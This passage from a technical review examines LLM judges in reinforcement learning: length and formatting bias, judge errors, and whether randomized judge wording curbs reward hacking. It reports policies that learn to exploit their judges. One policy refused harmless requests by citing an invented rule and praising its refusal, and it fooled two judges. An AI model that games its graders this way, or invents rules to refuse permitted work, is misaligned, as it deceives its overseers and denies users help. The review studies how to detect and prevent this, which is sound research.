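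The evidence is less clear on whether rewording changes the preference for length. A direct test would give a judge padded answers under several paraphrases of one instruction. The earlier paraphrase experiments measured agreement and accuracy, not how the judge treats long answers under each wording. *Judging the Judges* comes closer, although its prompts differ by much more than paraphrases do. One is a minimal request for a verdict, another adds five criteria, and a third requires step-by-step reasoning. None of the methods consistently reduced verbosity bias across the judges.

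The same experiments give clearer figures for a preference for formatting, which also survives a change of prompt. When two answers had the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and lists, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted one. The scores below use the same scale as those for padded answers. The third prompt combined criteria with step-by-step reasoning, and the judge read the pair in both orders.

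| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined prompt | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.60 | +0.74 | +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.73 | +0.63 |

If a developer drew one of these three prompts at random, the expected preference for formatted answers would be the average in the last column, which is only slightly below the preference with the minimal prompt. Drawing from paraphrases would probably reduce the preference even less, because paraphrases differ less than these prompts do. Some of the preference may be reasonable, because formatting can make an answer easier to read. But two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for these four judges.

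### Correcting for length directly

A developer can compare answers of similar length, estimate the effect of length and subtract it, or penalize long answers. All three methods risk removing useful detail along with the padding.

The first two methods come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a variant that uses a reference answer of about the same length as the answer being tested. In training, a developer could keep reference answers of several lengths for each prompt. Length alone would then neither help nor hurt a 600-word answer, because it would be compared with a 600-word reference, so this method would not correct a policy that already wrote too much. And because the length of an answer determines which reference it is compared with, the policy could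 learn to write answers of whatever length has the weakest reference.

The second method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024. In simplified form, it fits a regression to many verdicts:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

Setting the last term to zero then estimates how often A would win if the two answers were equally long. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, this made the benchmark harder to manipulate by writing more and brought its rankings closer to people's votes in Chatbot Arena.

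β includes both kinds of preference. Suppose that 100 extra words raise the log-odds by 0.5, with 0.3 due to the useful content those words usually contain and 0.2 due to verbosity bias. Subtracting the full 0.5 makes a typical useful addition count against an answer. An analysis cited in the same paper found that longer answers win mostly because they contain more information, so the justified part of β may be large. That share could shrink during training as a policy learns to write longer answers with less information in them.

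*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows how much the effect of correcting for length depends on the grader. It tested five reward models on school mathematics problems and measured how often each preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Correct solution is short: before → after | Correct solution is long: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
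| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Four of the five reward models did worse when the correct solution was long, which suggests that they were biased towards short solutions. The correction raised their accuracy on long solutions and barely lowered it on short ones. DeBERTa had the opposite bias, and its accuracy fell to slightly below chance after the correction, apparently because most of its skill had come from length. Correcting all five models on the assumption that graders prefer long answers would have made the other four worse.

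The third method adds a length term to the reward. In the notation of *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the policy trains on

R + λS

where *R* is the reward for the task, *S* depends on length and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Some penalties apply only above a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens, and are either constant or grow with the excess. Others depend on how long an answer is compared with the rest of its rollout group.

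A penalty strong enough to stop padding may also discourage useful detail. If 50 words of padding raise the judge's score by 0.08, a penalty of 0.1 for every 50 words removes the incentive to pad. But in the rubric about autumn leaves, mentioning the shorter days adds only 0.1 to the score, so a policy that needs 60 words to explain them would score higher by leaving them out.

GRPO can make even a tiny length penalty decisive, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge gives the same score to four answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, a penalty that grows linearly with length produces advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the penalty's strength. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the shortest answer whenever the judge scores all the answers equally. A penalty that starts only above a fixed limit avoids this for answers below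 the limit.

In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on a rubric reward raised a model's score on CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6. With a penalty on long reasoning, the score ended at 20.9, lower than before this stage of training. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens, but the model's reasoning shrank to an average of about 4,000. Because the penalty applied to the reasoning and not to the final answer, the result is little evidence of how penalizing padded answers would affect scores. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, a length penalty kept answers shorter than they would otherwise have been, though both the answers and the reasoning still grew.

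### Reversing what a criterion asks for

Rewording a criterion is pointless if its meaning has little effect on how the judge grades. Five paraphrases would then produce nearly the same verdicts, and the developer could mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by Gemma and LLaMA. They had Mistral-7B rewrite one criterion for each conversation to require the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked the same answer against both versions. It reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

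| The judge's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Met under one version only | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Not met under either version | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Met under both versions | 0.8% | 3.1% |

These results may overstate the judge's errors. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to advise taking a medicine with food, and the reversed version requires it to advise taking it on an empty stomach. An answer that never mentions food meets neither criterion, so "not met" is right both times. The judge should always reverse its verdict only if the second criterion is the exact negation of the first, such as "does not advise taking the medicine with food". The researchers checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but this doesn't guarantee an exact negation.

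The judge rarely accepted the same answer under contradictory versions of a criterion. Of the answers it accepted under at least one version, 95% for Gemma and 91% for LLaMA were accepted under only one. Its verdicts therefore seem to have depended partly on the criterion, and it seems mostly to have rejected answers by weak models that met few criteria of any kind.

Bagaria and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for training. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write two answers, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. In 17.8% of the pairs, it accepted only the answer meant to violate the criterion. A policy trained with a judge like this would gain little from meeting a criterion.

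Mistral-7B may have failed to write some of the answers as intended, although the researchers checked them. They list a temperature of 1.0 for every model query. If that included queries to the judge, sampling noise could explain many of the wrong verdicts, and averaging repeated calls would then help.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its accuracy was 80% to 88%, with "met" and "not met" verdicts weighted equally. The judge may still have used the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact dose, so even a careful judge's verdicts on it would be predictable.

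The judge in these experiments was a small model from 2024, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated grading, cites work in which negating the rubrics reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9. A drop that large would be unlikely if the judge had ignored its criteria.

### Unmet criteria and missing criteria

Even a judge that reads its criteria can give credit for ones that an answer doesn't meet. To measure how often a policy learns to exploit this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

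exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weaker judge, most of what the policy newly got credit for was not real progress. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their exploitation rates on medical questions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

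The panel can also make mistakes. On medical answers that experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. This is less of a concern for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the experts less often and whose exploitation rate rose during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

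- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer merely implied, or left out, as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the required claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were almost the same for both judges, both subjects and all stages of training. If different models make the same kinds of mistake, a single model may well make them under different wordings too. (Both judges come from OpenAI, so they may be more alike than two models chosen at random.)

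The judge's most common mistake was to credit answers that satisfied one required part of a criterion but missed another. These made up about a third of the wrong credits, even though the prompt told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. Rewording that instruction seems unlikely to fix the mistake. Splitting the criterion into separate ones would address it more directly.

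The second problem in these experiments had nothing to do with wrong marks. After training with the stronger judge, panel members who had the rubric preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%. They rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
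|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to include more of what the rubric listed, at the expense of qualities that the rubric hardly mentioned.

The wording of the instruction may have influenced this result. When the panel graded without the rubric, its prompt included a rule that a long answer with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible, but it favours the shorter answers from before training. A more neutral instruction might have produced a smaller difference, so it would be useful to test several wordings here.

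Randomizing the judge's instruction could reduce only the credit that the judge wrongly gives under some wordings but not others. A developer still has to add missing requirements to the rubric.

### Exploits that also fool the reference judge

A policy trained with a stronger judge may also learn exploits that are harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then used those models as judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

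All the policies eventually got close to the maximum score from their training judge. Their scores from the reference judge depended less on the accuracy of the training judge than on how it had learned to grade:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
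| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had copied the reference judge's reasoning agreed with it slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, but led to much higher scores from the reference judge.

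Those high scores did not reflect better answers. The reference score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. The researchers read 100 answers from one policy and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added a passage praising the refusal. The reference judge accepted the claim and gave these answers high scores. This may be because the training judges had copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same exploit worked on both.

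The policy also misled another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. That score placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. On the harder general prompts, the figure was only 39.1%. A second policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. These two figures include a statistical correction for style. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of the time, so the correction removed only a small part of its advantage.

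Liu and colleagues then tried to stop the exploit by changing the reference judge's prompt, which already contained rules against manipulative answers. They changed its format, content and structure, wrote rules aimed at this particular exploit, and added rules to the system prompt, which the model should treat as more important than the text it grades. The reference judge still failed to detect the exploit. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, but they are direct evidence that an exploit can still work after the prompt is reworded, even when the new prompt includes rules against it.

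The policy had trained against a judge with a fixed prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied prompts would have kept it from finding the exploit. Varied prompts might have reduced the reward from the exploit early on, when the policy had learned only part of it. But that would require some of the prompts to resist the exploit, and Liu and colleagues found none that did.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy learned a simpler way to exploit its judge.

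Liu and colleagues suggest that future work use several judges or prompts together. Adding GPT-4.1 to GPT-OSS-120B would probably not have been enough here, at least for creative writing, because both models rewarded the same kind of answer.

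## How to tell less exploitation from more noise

A policy trained with random wordings may exploit its judge less because it has learned less overall. Random wording makes the reward noisier, and noise can slow all learning. A policy that has changed little by step 400 has had little chance to find the judge's weaknesses. Researchers who compare runs only at the same step can't distinguish this slowdown from real protection.

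### Two runs with the same lead

The next table gives invented scores for three training runs, one with a fixed instruction and two with random wordings. In each pair, the first number is the training judge's score and the second is the reference judge's.

| Step | Fixed instruction | Random wording, only slower | Random wording, real protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.49 |
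| 200 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.57 |
| 400 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.56 |

At step 400, both policies trained with random wordings have a reference score of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for the policy trained with a fixed instruction. But the slower of the two has only reached the point that the fixed-instruction policy reached at step 200. Its score would also have fallen to 0.40 by step 800, and a developer could have gotten the same policy with half the training by stopping the fixed-instruction run at step 200.

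The protected policy had a training score of 0.80 at step 400. The fixed-instruction policy reached the same training score at step 300, when its reference score was 0.50. At equal training score, random wording therefore raised the reference score by 0.06, to 0.56, and slower learning can't explain that difference.

The rewards logged during training are unsuitable for this comparison because different instructions produced them. Researchers should save answers from every checkpoint and grade them all with the same instructions. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they compared dropout runs at equal levels of overclaim.

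Another option is to compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, an average over answers sampled from the policy:

distance = average of ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Comparing runs at equal distance can also mislead, because noise pushes the policy in useless directions. This adds distance without adding skill, so a noisy run can look worse than it should. If random wording comes out ahead at both equal training score and equal distance, slower learning is unlikely to explain its lead.

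### How much random error training tolerates

Random errors shrink the difference in reward between good and bad answers, but they don't reverse it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this for a grader that gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of correct answers it rejects. Then:

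expected reward = (1 − FP − FN) × true reward + FP

If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects 20% of correct ones (false negatives), a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The difference is 0.7, down from 1 with a judge that makes no errors, but correct answers still get more reward.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error of this kind a policy can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems and rewarded it for the share of three unit tests that its program passed. With probability *p*, they swapped passes and failures on every test for every answer in the rollout group. They redrew these errors each time a problem came up and evaluated the policies with the correct test results.

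Reversing all the results in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. The average advantage is therefore

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At *p* = 0.3, the average policy gradient is 40% as large as it would be without errors, but its direction is the same. At *p* = 0.5, it is zero.

Without errors, the policy scored 0.890 late in training. It scored within 1 percentage point of that at error rates from 5% to 20%. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped sharply at 40% and above. These results come from three to six runs per error rate, and the margins of error are wide. The true effect at 20% could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

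With a push 40% as strong, the policy finished only 2 points lower, probably because it had enough steps to catch up. The slowdown is therefore most likely to mislead researchers who measure before the runs have levelled off. Exploitation often starts late, so they could easily mistake a delay for prevention.

Plesner and colleagues found similar results on the GPQA science questions. The best score rose from 54.0% before training to 60.0% with correct rewards, and to 60.3% when they reversed 30% of the groups. With one run per setting and 198 test questions, these figures only show that training still worked.

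#### Errors shared by a group do less harm

The same amount of error can do more or less damage depending on how the errors are distributed within a rollout group. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns, each with a 10% error rate. The table gives the scores at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What they reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
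| All results for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All of one answer's results | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Single results | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both policies, errors shared by the group did less harm than errors drawn separately for each answer, which supports using one wording for the whole group. When 10% of groups are reversed, the answers in the other 90% are still ranked correctly. If each of 16 answers has its own 10% chance of a reversed score, only 19% of groups have no errors. However, several of these settings had only one or two runs, and a different wording rarely reverses a whole ranking.

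#### Errors that favour one behaviour

A developer can't tell from these error rates alone how much bias is tolerable. Suppose one judge accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, and another accepts wrong answers only if they open with a particular phrase, which at first appears in 10% of them. Both judges start with the same false-positive rate, but a policy can't raise the first judge's rate by writing differently. The second judge rewards wrong answers that use the phrase, so training makes the phrase more common until the judge accepts nearly every wrong answer.

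Real judges make errors of this kind. Cai and colleagues cite work in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. The biases planted in CHERRL always favoured one behaviour, and most of the policies learned to exploit them.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, and each was used in only one run, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

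A developer who knows the average error rates can correct the rewards for them. One of Cai and colleagues' corrections subtracts the false positive rate (FP) from each reward and divides by (1 − FP − FN), where FN is the false negative rate. GRPO cancels this correction, just as it cancels differences in harshness and spread between wordings. Cai and colleagues therefore fed the corrected values directly into the update, and report better mathematics scores than with uncorrected training. But the correction treats all accepted answers alike, so an accepted exploit still receives the same reward as an accepted correct answer.

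### A test with five arms

Training policies in five ways that differ only in the reward can separate the noise that random wording adds from its other effects. No published experiment on judge wording has done this. In the table, *k* is the number of judge calls averaged into each score, and the last two columns give the calls needed for a rollout group of 16 answers.

| Arm | How the judge scores each answer | Calls, k = 2 | Calls, k = 5 |
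|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Once, always with the same prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Repeated prompt | *k* times with the same prompt, averaged | 32 | 80 |
| Random wording | Once, with one wording drawn for the group | 16 | 16 |
| Averaged wordings | Once with each of *k* wordings, averaged | 32 | 80 |
| Added noise | Once with the same prompt, plus artificial noise | 16 | 16 |

With *k* = 1 there is nothing to average, and every arm needs 16 calls. Each comparison between two arms answers a different question:

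| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Added noise and fixed prompt | The effect of a noisier reward alone |
| Random wording and added noise | The effect of varied wording beyond its noise |
| Repeated prompt and fixed prompt | The effect of a steadier, finer score |
| Averaged wordings and repeated prompt | The effect of varied wording with equal calls |
| Averaged wordings and random wording | The effect of removing the randomness of the draw |

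If random wording and added noise reduce exploitation by the same amount, the benefit comes from noise, and stopping training earlier would probably work as well. If random wording reduces exploitation more at the same training score, varying the wording has removed some of the judge's errors. Subasic and colleagues acknowledged that their work on accuracy lacked a comparison between averaged wordings and a repeated prompt.

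Both arms that average judge calls should combine them in the same way, preferably by averaging the advantages instead of the scores. If the scores are averaged first, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can restore an exploit's full advantage.

#### Matching the noise

The comparison is fair only if the artificial noise is as large as the variation that random wording causes. Researchers can measure that variation before training by grading a sample of rollout groups under every wording. Shifts that affect a whole group equally shouldn't count, so researchers should subtract the group's average score under each wording before calculating how much each answer's score varies between wordings.

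Zero-mean noise with this variance, drawn separately for each answer, would disturb the ranking about as much as a change of wording does, but without favouring any kind of answer. The policy's answers change during training, so researchers would have to measure the variation again every so often to keep the noise matched.

Twice as many judge calls allow a closer match. The judge scores each answer under both the fixed prompt and a random wording. A program then shuffles the differences between the two scores among the answers in the group. The differences keep their sizes but no longer depend on the answers' content.

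#### Choosing the fixed prompt

If the fixed prompt happens to be the worst of the five wordings, random wording will look good merely because it also uses the other four. Repeating the experiment with the same fixed prompt wouldn't reveal this. With five runs per arm, researchers can use each wording as the fixed prompt in one run, so that the arms with a fixed prompt and those with random wording use the same wordings overall.

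#### How many runs

Training the same policy twice can give noticeably different results. In *Rubric Dropout*, two runs of one method differed by 3.1 points, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of roughly 2 points. With *n* runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is then

2 × √(2/n)

The standard error of the difference between arms is 2.8 points with one run per arm and 1.3 with five. A true difference of 2 points would need eight runs per arm just to be twice its standard error.

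Whether a run shows exploitation also depends partly on chance. Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 21 runs (57%) in which Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with planted exploits on hard prompts. Suppose every run has a 57% chance of exploitation, whatever the judge's wording. If researchers train one policy with a fixed prompt and one with random wording, exploitation will appear only in the fixed-prompt run about 24% of the time, and random wording will seem to work even though it had no effect.

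#### What it costs

Eight runs in each of five arms make 40 training runs. Plesner and colleagues' runs each took about 64 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so 40 would take about 2,560 hours. Training a smaller policy takes less time. Lyu and colleagues needed about five hours per run for their policy of 1.5 billion parameters, or about 200 hours for 40 runs.

Judge calls can also take up much of the training time. They took up most of it in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 32 answers to each of 64 prompts per step and so needed 2,048 calls. With *k* = 5, the same step would need 10,240. With 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, a step needs 1,024 calls for *k* = 1, 2,048 for *k* = 2 and 5,120 for *k* = 5.

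Grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies these numbers again. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), works this way. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps, with 256 answers per step and an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, which required about 95,000 calls. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and its fees for the whole run were about $12. Even five times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the processors in many training runs, but a stronger judge could change this.

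### Measuring exploitation outside the training judge

The training judge's score rises in every arm, so the test needs measures that the policy didn't train on. New wordings of the judge's prompt are the cheapest. Researchers can keep a few wordings out of training and use them to grade the saved answers. Since some wordings are stricter than others, they should compare gains instead of raw scores:

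wording-specific gain = gain under the training wording − average gain under the new wordings

Suppose training raises a policy's score from 0.50 to 0.80 under the training wording, but only from 0.55 to 0.70 under the new wordings. The wording-specific gain is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so half of the apparent progress depends on the training wording. The other half may be real progress or may come from errors the judge makes under every wording. If varied wording works as intended, the wording-specific gain should be lower in the random-wording arm than in the added-noise arm.

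New questions can't reveal such errors if the same judge grades them, because a policy that had learned to exploit the errors would do so on new questions too. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientific documents. Its score on unseen questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the grader was GPT-OSS-20B, which had also supplied the rewards and helped select the best checkpoint. They acknowledge that this result can't rule out exploitation specific to that judge.

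They also tested the policy on four benchmarks scored against known answers instead of by a judge. Its scores rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K, 2.8 on MATH and between 8 and 9 on two versions of GPQA, so the improvement was probably not all exploitation. But the GPQA scores started at about 25%, no better than guessing among four options, so some of that gain may come from giving answers in the expected format. The results also come from one training run.

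#### Changing the judge without changing the answers

A different judge is a better check, provided that it grades the same answers. On 81 validation prompts, the average score of Rao and Callison-Burch's policy rose from 0.756 to 0.795 under its training judge, a gain of 0.039. Under another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was only 0.023 and could have been due to chance. The difference might mean that about 40% of the improvement was exploitation, or it might come from the answers, because they generated new ones for the second judge.

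The second gain was also likely to be smaller because Rao and Callison-Burch had chosen the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts and the same judge. The highest of ten noisy scores is usually partly luck, and luck doesn't carry over to new answers. Having both judges grade both sets of answers would separate these explanations. If the gain on the original answers were also smaller under the second judge, the change of judge would be responsible. If the gain on the new answers were also smaller under the first judge, luck would be the likelier cause.

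In this run, the average answer on the validation prompts shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so the policy didn't raise its score by padding. Length is worth recording in all five arms because it is easy to measure and reveals padding, one of the most common exploits. When another judge or a person compares answers from different arms, the answers should be matched for length, since a preference for long answers could otherwise decide the result.

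#### Judges that never saw the rubric

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used two judges that had no part in training. The policy rewrote users' questions as search queries. A fixed search system then found passages, and a fixed language model answered the question from them. One reward measured only whether the passages contained the answer. The other also included a judge's marks on a rubric based on experts' explanations.

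Two judges from other model families then rated the final answers without seeing the rubric. The next table gives their average rating, from 0 to 1, with the best of three rubric weights.

| Passages given to the answering model | Search reward only | With rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7432 | 0.7554 |
| 10 | 0.7528 | 0.7616 |

The gains are only about one point, but both judges gave higher ratings at all three rubric weights. The share of questions for which the answer appeared in the top three passages, which can be measured without a judge, also rose, from 71.9% to 74.0%. The algorithm, data and starting model were the same for both rewards, so only the reward could have made a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

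This policy had little opportunity to fool the second pair of judges, because they read only answers by a separate model that training didn't change. A policy that writes its own answers can fool more than one judge with the same exploit, as Liu and colleagues' policy did when it misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

The five-arm test therefore also needs human ratings. People can compare pairs of saved answers from two arms at equal training score, without seeing the rubric or knowing which arm each answer came from. If raters truly prefer one arm 55% of the time, about 400 pairs would put the expected result two standard errors from an even split. Raters need enough time and expertise to check claims, or they may favor confident-sounding answers, as a judge model does.

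### Steadier verdicts and better policies

A steadier judge doesn't always produce a better policy, so researchers can't skip most of this work by choosing the prompt with the most consistent verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this relationship by changing the format of the judge's verdicts. They trained two small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) on medical and science questions, pairing each policy with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change of format.

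The judge usually graded each criterion in a separate call, writing an explanation and then a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers also measured whether verdicts stayed the same across repeated calls and across neutral, strict and lenient instructions.

| Format | Effect on the judge's verdicts | Effect on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | More repeatable in 7 of 8 settings | Better than yes-or-no in 10 of 16 comparisons |
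| Verdict without an explanation | Most repeatable of the three orders | Best of the three in 3 of 16 |
| Verdict, then explanation | Least affected by strictness in 7 of 8 settings | Best of the three in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | Less repeatable in 7 of 8 settings | Better than separate calls in 6 of 16 |

(The three orders are explanation first, explanation last and no explanation. Some comparisons ended in ties for the best score.)

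More repeatable verdicts coincided with better policies in some rows but not in others. The format that left out the explanation gave the most repeatable verdicts but rarely produced the best policy. A judge that makes the same mistake on every call is perfectly repeatable, and the policy can exploit that mistake more easily.

The judge's accuracy was an equally poor guide to policy quality. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues think the finer scale helped because fewer answers tied. Averaging wordings may also help partly by reducing ties, and the repeated-prompt arm would help show how much of the benefit comes from this.

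But breaking ties isn't enough by itself. In the search experiment, a reward based only on whether the search found the answer varied within just 6.5% of rollout groups. The finer search reward varied within 41.4%, so the policy learned from about six times as many groups. Yet the queries it wrote after this training found the answer in the top three passages no more often than the users' original questions did (71.9% in both cases). The queries improved only when rubric marks were added to the reward.

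Most of the differences between formats were small, and a coin toss would favour a given format in at least 10 of 16 comparisons 23% of the time. Repeated runs make the results more reliable than single runs would, but the 16 comparisons are not independent because each policy appears in two of them. Changing the format also affected repeatability, accuracy and ties at the same time. The scores measure only how good the policies became, not how much each one exploited its judge. The results are a good reason to measure the policy directly instead of relying on the judge's consistency.

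### Predicting which exploits survive random wording

A developer can estimate before training which exploits random wording might stop. Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploit using the product they call an exploit's exposure. Exposure also predicts how soon exploitation begins, because the number of steps before it began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

Random wording doesn't change how often the starting policy produces an exploit, but it can reduce how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts an exploit 90% of the time under one of five wordings and never under the other four. Choosing among the five at random lowers the average acceptance rate to 18%, a fifth of the rate under the vulnerable wording. Exploitation that would have begun at step 60 in a run using only the vulnerable wording should then begin around step 300 in a run with random wording.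 Researchers who stopped both runs at step 200 would conclude that random wording had prevented exploitation, when it had only delayed it.

Random wording could also prevent the exploit altogether. An answer gains from GRPO only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of its group. In a large group where the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, the average advantage of an exploit is

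(acceptance rate of the exploit − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts. The next table uses this figure for every wording.

| Judge's wording | Average acceptance of the exploit | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, vulnerable | 90% | +1.75 |
| Random, two of five vulnerable | 36% | +0.40 |
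| Random, one of five vulnerable | 18% | −0.05 |
| Fixed, not vulnerable | 0% | −0.50 |

With one vulnerable wording in five, training very slightly discourages the exploit. With two in five, training still reinforces it, only more slowly.

However, a developer who picked one of the five wordings and kept it might have avoided the exploit by luck. If one wording is vulnerable, a fixed choice has an 80% chance of avoiding the exploit and a 20% chance of rewarding it heavily. Random wording removes that worst case. But if two are vulnerable, a fixed choice has a 60% chance of avoiding the exploit, while random wording rewards it in every run. Random wording might then lead to exploitation in more runs of the five-arm test than a fixed prompt would, even though exploitation starts later in each run.

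Blocking one exploit may also lead to another. When Lyu and colleagues programmed the reward to reject the first exploit from an earlier run, a different one appeared only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had. They also found that later in training, the first exploit was sometimes replaced by a second, which the judge accepted more often. If the same happens with random wording, a long run would tend to favour exploits that work under every wording, because the judge accepts those most often on average.

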